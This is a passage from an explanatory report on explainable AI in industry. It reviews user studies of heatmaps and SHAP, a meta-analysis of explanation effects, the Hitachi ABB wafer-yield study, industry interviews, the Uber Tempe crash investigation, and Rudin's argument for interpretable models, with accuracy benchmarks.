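Eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mold when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of cases, compared with 75% without a box. They seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong there and concluded that the AI had made a mistake. Blind trust can't explain their errors, since the AI's verdict was correct.

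Müller and colleagues compare this with an AI that labels a photograph "dog" but highlights the grass. Nobody would conclude that the picture shows another animal, because the dog is plainly visible. Checking the other 80 chocolate bars takes effort, so participants may just have been saving time. They may also not have known that an AI can reach the right verdict and still give a wrong explanation.

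Whether highlights help a plant depends on how often they are misplaced. In the second experiment, well-placed boxes prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty molds, and misplaced boxes caused about 25. At those rates, highlights would reduce missed faults unless more than about 55% of the highlights were misplaced. This assumes that inspectors react to a box the same way however often the boxes are wrong, which is unlikely. Even a method that misplaced few highlights overall could regularly misplace them for one kind of fault, and inspectors would then keep missing that kind.

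The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and two thirds of the molds were faulty, a far higher share than in most plants. Real heatmaps are also blurrier than a red box. But the wafer audit suggests that misplaced highlights are a realistic problem.

### The average effect across studies

Results from single experiments vary widely, so *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which had people choose between options that were objectively right or wrong. Haag expressed the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. An effect of 0.5 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 69% of the people without them. An effect of 0.1 corresponds to about 54%, and no effect corresponds to 50%.

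| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs. no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations vs. AI without | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Same, feature attribution only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
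| Same, similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison of explained AI with no AI includes about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with unexplained AI includes about 7,700. An explained AI clearly helps people who would otherwise have no AI, but nearly all of that help seems to come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

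Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the experiment began. The reported benefits were largest in the four high-risk studies and almost zero in the 17 low-risk studies. The 12 studies rated as having some concerns fell in between, at 0.11. Without the high-risk studies, the interval includes zero.

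Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Feature attribution was the only type with a statistically significant benefit of its own. But the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough that either could be better than feature attribution, or worse than no explanation.

On the same scale, the published Siemens results work out at about 1.0 for balanced accuracy, more than ten times the average, and the radiologists' results at about 0.5. One likely reason is that the explanation was easy to check. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), Romy Müller, who also led the chocolate study, cites Fok and Weld's suggestion that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's prediction. A Siemens worker could compare the marked spot with the same spot on a faultless board, but an operator who reads that vibration contributed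 5 points to an alarm can't verify the alarm that way. A plant should therefore not expect a bar chart of such contributions on a pump controller to match the Siemens result.

### Trust and responsibility

Explanations can also change how people feel about the AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which 200 participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI advised every participant, and 102 of them also saw a SHAP explanation of its advice. The AI was about 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to provoke clear errors.

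They were mainly interested in people who started with the right answer and gave it up for wrong advice. After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with following less wrong advice. But people who found the AI transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and these views were associated with following more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects when the advice was right.

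The experiment randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links between the ratings and the decisions are correlations. Someone might hold the AI responsible because they had already followed it several times. If the effect is real, it is a problem for a plant that relies on an operator to catch the AI's mistakes. The operator is still answerable to the plant, but might check less carefully because the AI seems to be in charge. An explanation could then weaken the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

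*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarly discouraging result in personnel selection. Across five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees, explanations did not offset the harm done by wrong advice.

### Whether people understand the model

To test understanding, researchers have to ask participants about the model instead of the product, for example by having them predict the model's next output or find out whether it relies on something irrelevant. To keep the studies comparable, Haag excluded 15 articles in which people predicted the model's output, so the small average gain doesn't measure how well people understood the models.

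Müller's review does include such tasks. It covers 68 studies of heatmaps and similar highlights on images, and separates tasks about the image, such as finding a tumor, from tasks about the AI. Highlights helped more often in tasks about the AI, but in both groups many studies found no benefit, and some found harm. The benefits were mostly limited to cases where the AI's prediction was wrong in tasks about the AI, and to cases where it was right in tasks about the image, as with the radiologists.

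This is somewhat encouraging for engineers who look for faults in a model, because wrong predictions are the ones they want to understand. But they may still miss a fault they aren't expecting, as Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with unsuspected cues showed.

Highlights are also limited because, as Müller points out, they show which part of an image the AI is using but not how it uses it. A heatmap over a solder joint doesn't show whether the AI flagged the joint for its shape, its color or a reflection from the lamp. The Siemens workers could have made all their gains without learning that their AI simply compared each board with faultless ones.

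The choice of highlighting method affected people's performance surprisingly little in the studies Müller reviewed. Automated scores for how well a heatmap matches the model also tend to conflict with the results of user studies. A plant that has tested an explanation for faithfulness therefore still has to test it with the people who will use it.

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. According to Müller, highlights often raise people's trust in an AI without improving the decisions they make with it. Users can even rate one method higher than another and perform worse with it.

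None of these experiments gave participants the records of a failure and asked them why the system had failed or who was at fault. An accident investigator has to answer those questions, and people's success at spotting faulty chocolate is weak evidence of how well they would do so. An investigator usually has days instead of seconds, and may be able to run the model again. More time might make a complicated explanation more useful, but it also lets the investigator look for the cause in other ways.

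A plant with recorded readings and a working copy of its model can run its own test of how well engineers understand the model. It could show them explanations of 20 past alarms, then give them altered readings and ask whether the alarm would sound. Running the model on the same readings would give the correct answers. A second group, given the alarms without explanations, would provide a baseline for how well engineers can guess. The test could reveal mistakes such as concluding from the toy model's Shapley values that heat alone would set off the alarm.

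## Evidence from working plants and accident investigations

A plant can test an explanation by acting on it. If an explanation traces defects to one machine, engineers can send products through another machine and count the defects again. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, describe such a test at a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, which makes power transistors. (Julian Senoner also led the later circuit-board experiment at Siemens.)

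### From Shapley values to a different machine

The factory turns silicon wafers into chips in 200 process steps and tests their quality only at the end. Yield is the share of chips that pass. To keep its real yields secret, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch in the records scored 0 and the best 100. The average score was 82.1.

The researchers went from attribution to intervention in five steps:

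1. They trained a set of decision trees on 957 batches to predict a batch's yield from 3,614 measurements. On 240 other batches, the predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 for always guessing the average.
2. They calculated the Shapley value of every measurement in every training batch.
3. They averaged the size of these values for each measurement, ignoring the sign, and added up the averages for each process step. One implantation step, which alters how the silicon conducts, came first with 4.18 points. An etching step came second with 2.30, and 159 of the 200 steps had less than 0.1.
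4. They asked the engineers what could be changed. Nobody could set the measurements in these two steps directly, but the engineers suspected that they depended on which machine did the work.
5. They averaged the Shapley values by machine and picked the best machine for each step. In implantation, two machines averaged −13.4 and −11.4, and the third 2.4. In etching, the four machines averaged −13.5, −12.5, −0.9 and 1.6.

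Hitachi ABB then made a new batch of 24 wafers and split it into four groups of six. All the wafers went through the same machines except in these two steps. The table shows the rescaled yields:

| | Worst-rated etching machine | Best-rated etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-rated implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best-rated implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Both changes raised the yield, as expected from the Shapley values, but by very different amounts. Changing only the implantation machine added 12.4 points, while changing only the etching machine added 47.5, even though the gap between the best and worst machines was similar in the two steps (about 16 points in implantation and 15 in etching). Once the etching machine had been changed, the better implantation machine added just 0.3. Senoner and colleagues explain that the gains can't simply be added together because a damaged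 chip can't be restored. They also note that implantation had ranked higher because the factory had used its bad implantation machines more often.

An engineer with only a chart of the Shapley values could have compared it with what the staff already believed, but could not have discovered any of this. The chart also couldn't rule out a coincidence, for example that the badly rated etching machines had received wafers already damaged in an earlier step. The experiment tested the claim about the factory directly, which is the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin ask for. The company's experts also suggested physical causes. The bad implantation machines were prone to stray particles, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers.

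The experiment does not show that SHAP described the model faithfully, because an unfaithful explanation that happened to identify the scratching machines would have led to the same gain.

### What the improvement was measured against

The paper's best-known result is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, the share of chips that fail. This figure compares the six wafers that received both changes with the factory's historical average (86.0 against 82.1 on the rescaled measure). It does not use the control group, which was made on the worst-rated machines and was therefore much worse than normal production.

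The comparison with the factory's average is weak, because the yields of past batches had a standard deviation of 12.3 points, and six wafers from one batch could easily beat the average by 3.9 points by chance. Half of all past batches scored above 85.5. A minority of very bad batches lowered the factory's average, and the new routing would help by avoiding those. The difference of 47.8 points within the experimental batch is much stronger evidence that the machines mattered, but it does not measure how much the factory gained overall.

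Hitachi ABB later used the method on a different chip with poor yields. The model singled out two etching steps, the engineers changed both, and yield loss fell by 51.3% between February–June and July–August 2020. No production line kept the old process for comparison, so other changes that summer may have contributed. Still, the company's usual combination of correlation analysis and expert knowledge had not identified either step.

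Simpler methods also did worse on the first chip. A linear model identified the implantation step but missed the etching step, and a single decision tree missed one of the bad etching machines. Both proposed changes were choices of machine, so a list of average yields by machine would have been another useful comparison.

The method has limitations. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. Because the temperature never varies, no model can learn from the records that it causes defects. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025) adds that standard Shapley values may not suit chip production, because they consider combinations of steps that no wafer could physically go through. SHAP's usual baseline also does not account for factories processing wafers in lots.

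Accountability is harder than process improvement in one respect. The researchers averaged over 957 batches, so errors in individual explanations could partly cancel out, but a customer who complains about one batch needs an explanation that is right for that batch.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021), an article by the developers of an IBM software toolkit, reports a similar success at another chip maker. The chip maker's engineers wanted a small decision tree they could read, so the developers used a neural network to make such a tree more accurate. The tree's main inputs included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The article describes no comparison group. Plants that try an explanation method and gain nothing have little reason to publish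 the result, so these two successes don't show how often such methods help.

### What people in industry use explanations for

Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) reports on 36 interviews about explanations in manufacturing. Siemens sells industrial AI, and 21 of the interviewees were its own staff. The group included 11 data scientists and 8 managers but only 2 service technicians, and the paper lists no machine operators.

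Developers found explanations most useful for debugging, testing and evaluating models. Service technicians wanted to know how certain a system's output was and what had caused an alarm. Commercial motives included standing out from competitors and entering strictly regulated markets like food, drugs and aerospace. But Siemens concluded that manufacturers had not yet put explanation methods fully into practice, and some of the data scientists cared only about performance figures.

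According to the interviews, data scientists also tended to avoid taking responsibility for their models because they found it hard to test them and understand the risks. The recommended remedies were traceability and a complete chain of responsibility for each product, which a company can set up without post-hoc explanation. On certification, many interviewees thought explanations could help authorities understand a model, while others wanted the authorities to test it as a black box.

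For a smaller study from May 2026, *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers who would use the predictions. All four worked at the chip maker Infineon, where Mević also works, and each interview lasted about 15 minutes. The engineers hardly used AI in their daily work and still relied on statistics and manual checks. None asked for attribution scores like those SHAP produces. Engineers who supervised production wanted to know what was wrong and where to look. Those who developed new processes wanted to know how certain a prediction was and what would happen if they changed a setting.

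Mević and Krivić report that the engineers agreed that people, not the AI, must answer for a wrong prediction. Management should decide who is responsible before the system goes into use. Four people at one company can't represent the industry, but their answer agrees with the recommendations in the Siemens interviews.

EXPLAIN, a European research project that ended in 2025, developed explanations for eight uses of AI in the process industries. One was at pulp mills, where operators try to keep the kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, close to a target such as 30. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues first observed and interviewed ten operators at two Swedish mills. When the value drifted, the operators plotted related variables over the previous few hours. If they could not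 find the cause that way, they looked for a similar episode from weeks, months or even a year earlier and checked what had worked then.

The prototype copies this habit. It forecasts the kappa value, shows which inputs mattered most, and retrieves from the records five similar episodes in which the value stayed between 27 and 32. These episodes serve as counterfactuals, and because they really happened, they avoid the physically impossible inputs that a mathematical search can produce. Five operators tried the prototype and preferred having both kinds of explanation, but they struggled to judge how similar the old episodes were to the current one. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the prototype with surveys and interviews, so they measured the operators' opinions and not the quality of the pulp.

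ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by the program that ran EXPLAIN, reports that four prototypes reached at least demonstration in a realistic environment. One company now sells a vibration monitoring tool, and another uses a tool in-house to set up visual inspection. The summary reports large time and cost savings from the inspection tool but gives no figures.

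The project's main motives were trust and adoption. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook for developers, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, warns that operators often do not distinguish between a model and its explanation. A bad explanation at the pump could therefore lead an operator to dismiss a correct alarm. In *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) describe a similar risk from their work on steel plants, metro trains, wind farms and vehicles. They say that an imprecise explanation in the transport industry can mislead a maintenance team into leaving a faulty part unrepaired, but they do not report how often this happens.

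The most recent figures come from a survey that was not limited to industry. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. They could name several goals:

| Goal | Respondents out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 20 |
| Increasing trust | 20 |
| Debugging a model | 18 |
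| Complying with regulations | 3 |

Eight of the 34 participants either did not check whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were. Fifteen said not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem. Yet 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

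*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) similarly cites earlier findings that engineers in many fields use explanation tools mainly for debugging, and that data scientists often trust them too much. The practitioners in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* were not very satisfied with current explanation methods. Compliance matters more in some settings. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) reports interviews about AI tools that help write requirements and design documents in safety-critical industries. Because the tools did not explain their output, staff had to check it by hand, which often canceled out the time saved.

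People in industry therefore seem to use explanations mainly for debugging, understanding processes, and persuading colleagues and customers to trust a system. Using them to persuade is risky for accountability, because an explanation chosen to win trust may leave out the model's weaknesses. No one in these studies described using a post-hoc explanation to determine who was accountable for a bad decision.

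### The crash in Tempe

Few, if any, public investigations of factory accidents reconstruct a decision by a learned model. Companies tend to keep incident records confidential, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how many accidents there have been. Road accidents are much better documented.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with an automated driving system made by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recorded data and a playback of the events from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the system classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

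| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
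| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 meters away. The car could have stopped within about 40 meters at the hardest braking the software allowed.

The investigators could explain the failure because they also knew the system's design rules. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. When it finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and for such cases the design called only for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles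 per hour.

This account is based on logs and knowledge of the design, without heatmaps or Shapley values. The playback showed what the system had recorded and did not rerun its models on altered inputs.

The NTSB attributes the failure to recognize a pedestrian to a design that did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the timeline doesn't link the learned system's individual changes in classification, such as the one from "vehicle" to "unknown object", to anything in the sensor data. A post-hoc explanation might have helped Uber's engineers find the reasons for these changes, but they could make the system safer without one. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changes, which helps whatever the reason for the change.

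Other evidence, from in-car video and company records, showed what the operator and Uber had done. The video showed that the operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had looked down toward the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The operator looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the test unit had no separate safety division.

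Simulation helped investigators examine what could have prevented the crash. Uber's system had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber told the investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

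The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Streetsblog SF (2019) reported that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges against Uber and that the company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Although the explanation of the crash was unusually complete, no court decided how much responsibility Uber bore.

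### A verdict and a rehearsal

In Benavides v. Tesla, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped a phone and was reaching for it. In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company said it would appeal.

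Access to the car's data was a major point of dispute. The car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla, but the company told the plaintiffs that it could not find the file. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the record. A plant that depends on its supplier for the readings behind an alarm could face the same problem, and may not have its own copy to search.

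The jury decided the question of fault, which the Tempe investigation had left open, but its verdict explained less about the technology. The percentages of fault don't show which evidence persuaded the jury or why the software acted as it did.

Robot accidents raise the same questions, and researchers can stage them to practice investigating. Alan Winfield, Marina Jirotka and colleagues, who developed the "ethical black box" recorder, designed mock accidents for this purpose. In one scenario, an elderly woman who lives with an assistance robot is found on the floor of her apartment, and investigators have to combine the robot's records with witness interviews. The organizers know the cause of a staged accident, so they could also use it to test post-hoc explanations. They could give one team of investigators only the logs and another team the logs with explanations, then compare how often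 each team found the true cause.

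## Models built to be read directly

The Tempe investigators could explain the crash largely because they knew the rules engineers had written into the software, such as the one-second delay before braking. A plant can aim for the same knowledge of its own system by choosing an interpretable model.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that agreed with a black box on every input would be an equally good model that people could read, so nobody would need the black box. A post-hoc explanation of a real black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and an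 engineer investigating a single alarm can't tell whether it is right for that alarm.

Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can mislead. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

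The argument works best against surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model. A narrower claim, such as a counterfactual, can be exactly true. If the plant replays the pump alarm with normal vibration readings and the alarm stays silent, that result involves no approximation. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals because people often have to combine a model's output with facts that weren't in its input. Suppose the operator knows that a crew was drilling next to the pump that night. The counterfactual shows only that the alarm would have stayed silent at normal vibration levels. A readable model shows how many points each level of vibration adds, so the operator can discount the part that came from the drill.

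Rudin also argues that making a model readable usually sacrifices little accuracy, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data organized into meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which brought significant improvements. The most accurate models in the end were small and readable.

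Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Rule lists, trees and equations

In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the case. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

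An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimizing

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule joins the list only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took less than a minute for this dataset.

Short models also have fewer inputs that can be wrong. COMPAS uses more than 130 items. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a model with three items. The same arithmetic applies to a model whose inputs come from plant sensors that can work loose.

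Rudin says COMPAS might be interpretable if its owner published it. A plant likewise can't read a rule list locked inside a supplier's controller, so a contract for a readable model has to include the right to read it.

A decision tree arranges its conditions in branches. If the tree is six conditions deep, any single decision depends on at most six of them, however many branches the tree has. The usual methods for building trees choose one condition at a time without looking for the best tree overall, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

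Engineers were fitting equations to test data long before machine learning. A standard formula for ball bearings gives the life that 90% of them reach, in millions of revolutions, as (C/P)³, where P is the load and C is the bearing's load rating. Doubling the load cuts that life to an eighth. Symbolic regression automates this work by searching many possible formulas for one that is short and accurate.

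### One alarm through an additive model

An additive model has a separate curve for each input. To make a prediction, the computer looks up one value on each curve and adds them to a constant. Many versions also have surfaces for pairs of inputs:

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is the constant, fᵢ is the curve for input i, and fᵢⱼ is the surface for inputs i and j. If y is a probability, g(y) is usually its log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)).

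Suppose a model of this type had raised the false pump alarm:

| Term | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −4.0 |
| Temperature | 91 °C | +1.6 |
| Vibration | 8 mm/s | +1.4 |
| Time since last greasing | 900 hours | +0.6 |
| Temperature and vibration together | 91 °C and 8 mm/s | +2.2 |
| Sum | | 1.8 |

A sum of 1.8 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.8) = 0.86. The alarm threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a sum of 1.39, so the sum was 0.41 above the threshold. The time since greasing added 0.6. If a mechanic had greased the bearing the day before and forgotten to log it, and the curve is at zero for fresh grease, the sum should have been 1.2. The probability would then have been 0.77, and the alarm would not have sounded. The manager could check this by redoing the calculation and asking the mechanic.

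The model adds up the points to produce its output, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. The toy model f = 4t + 2v + 6tv is also an additive model, with one pair term. Its formula shows the 6 points for the combination separately, whereas SHAP splits them between the two sensors.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, traces a real decision in the same way. The model uses three surfaces to predict whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, the constant and the three surfaces give

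−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 ≈ −1.92

which is a survival probability of 13%, and the passenger did in fact die. The large negative value comes from the surface for age and ticket class. Without it, the sum would be 0.092, and the model would narrowly have predicted survival.

Koike designed this model because ordinary additive models are often too irregular to read. In the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used type, the curves for age and fare were so uneven that a trend was hard to see. Koike allows only smooth surfaces with a single peak or valley. The loss of accuracy depends on the data. With 15 such surfaces, the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was 66, compared with 49 for an EBM with surfaces for pairs of variables and 100 for an EBM without them.

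### Adding physics and engineering rules

In a hybrid model, engineers write equations for the physics they trust and add a learned part for the rest. For the pump, an equation for friction and cooling might predict a bearing temperature of 78 °C at that night's load and water flow. A learned correction, which the engineers have capped at 2 °C in either direction, adds 1.5 °C. The sensor reads 91 °C, which is 11.5 °C hotter than expected, and the alarm sounds because the difference is above 10 °C. An investigator can tell that the learned part didn't cause the alarm without understanding how it works, because even the maximum correction would have left a difference of 11 °C.

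*A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general system with such a capped correction and tests it on river flow at five stations in the Potomac basin. During a calm month, the system did no better than a forecast of unchanged flow. During 254 days that included extreme floods, its typical error 90 minutes ahead was 108 cubic feet per second, while the no-change forecast and the neural networks were off by 892 to 3,007. The learned correction halved the error, but only when the fixed equations were systematically wrong. The test covered only one river basin, and the method requires someone to know what form the equations should take.

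Engineering rules can also be attached to a neural network. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, from November 2026, describes a "neurosymbolic" project with funding from the US Department of Energy. The team plans trials on weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and on rebalancing an assembly line at General Motors. In the weld trial, neural networks will look for cracks, pores and other defects. A knowledge graph, a web of linked facts from welding rules and standards, will then connect each defect to its likely causes. For example, the system might list an electrode that moved too fast as a possible cause of pores.

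Penn State has announced plans but no results. If the system works, the graph will explain why pores indicate a high travel speed. It will not explain why the network classified a dark spot in the image as a pore, which a manufacturer disputing a rejected weld would probably ask about.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes a similar division for language models. Leonelli argues that Rudin's choice no longer exists where language models have become infrastructure, because no decision tree can replace them. The language model would translate text into the variables of a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that experts can inspect, and the network would do the reasoning. So far this is only a concept.

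### How much accuracy readability costs

Recent benchmarks give a less favorable picture than Rudin's grid project. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets in table form, a few of them from engineering, such as the strength of concrete. They used the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means winning ten comparisons out of eleven. The last column shows how much lower the error of the best model for each dataset was, on average:

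| Model | Type | Elo | Best model's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Additive | 1292 | 14.4% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive | 1236 | 15.0% |
| XGBoost, standard settings | Boosted trees | 1229 | 12.4% |
| Random forest, standard settings | Many trees | 1000 | 21.0% |

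These ratings imply that the best neural network would beat the best EBM about 83% of the time. The best EBM entry also combines several tuned versions, which makes it harder to read than the single tuned EBM ranked below it. But that single EBM had about the same Elo rating as XGBoost on standard settings, the kind of model many engineers would try first.

Opaque models have since improved further. The current leaders are foundation models for tables, pretrained on artificial data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, gives the model an Elo rating of 1866 and tuned LightGBM 1404. The report doesn't include the EBM in this comparison, and its ratings can't be compared directly with those from 2025. But since LightGBM was well ahead of the EBM in 2025, the gap between readable models and the best opaque ones has probably grown.

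Foundation models may have a smaller lead on factory data, because plants often want predictions for machines that aren't in their records. *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 datasets, found that foundation models did best on small datasets with randomly chosen test cases. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks did better on large datasets and on groups absent from training. *TabPFN-3.5* has narrowed this gap but not closed it.

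Additive models may have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one with pair surfaces that ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification, across 300 datasets. They then took 40 of the datasets in which models predict a quantity from purely numerical inputs, removed connected regions of the data from each, trained on the rest and tested on what they had removed. After they excluded datasets that were too easy or too hard for both their model and LightGBM, 22 remained. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM in 18 of them. On the dataset for predicting concrete strength, for example, the share of variation their model explained fell by 0.19, while LightGBM's fell by 0.46. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of that, and without them it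 is about 0.10.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons and judged the trade-off between readability and performance modest for many uses of tabular data, with additive models most competitive on smaller datasets. The simplest models can perform much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) scores several models from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. The average scores are 0.83 for boosted trees, 0.81 for a neural network built to be readable, 0.76 for single trees and 0.58 for logistic regression, which gives each input one fixed weight.

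For tables of meaningful sensor values, a good readable model often comes close to the accuracy of an ordinary black box, but usually not to that of the best one. This weakens Rudin's stricter rule, because a supplier can often point to an opaque model that is slightly more accurate. The weaker rule holds up better because the plant would see the size of the difference and decide whether the extra accuracy is worth having.

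None of these benchmarks tests images, sound or raw signals, where the gap is much harder to close. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks some interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs. Images are an extreme case. A dark pixel may belong to a crack, a shadow or a bolt hole, depending on hundreds of pixels around it, so a curve for that one pixel is useless. The same is true of a single reading from a microphone or a fast vibration sensor.

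Engineers can sometimes get around this by turning the signal into a table. If they know how often the balls in a bearing pass a damaged spot, they can measure the vibration at that frequency and give the additive model one meaningful number. This works for damage they already know how to describe, but it won't help much with a flaw of unpredictable shape in woven fabric.

### Objections to readable models

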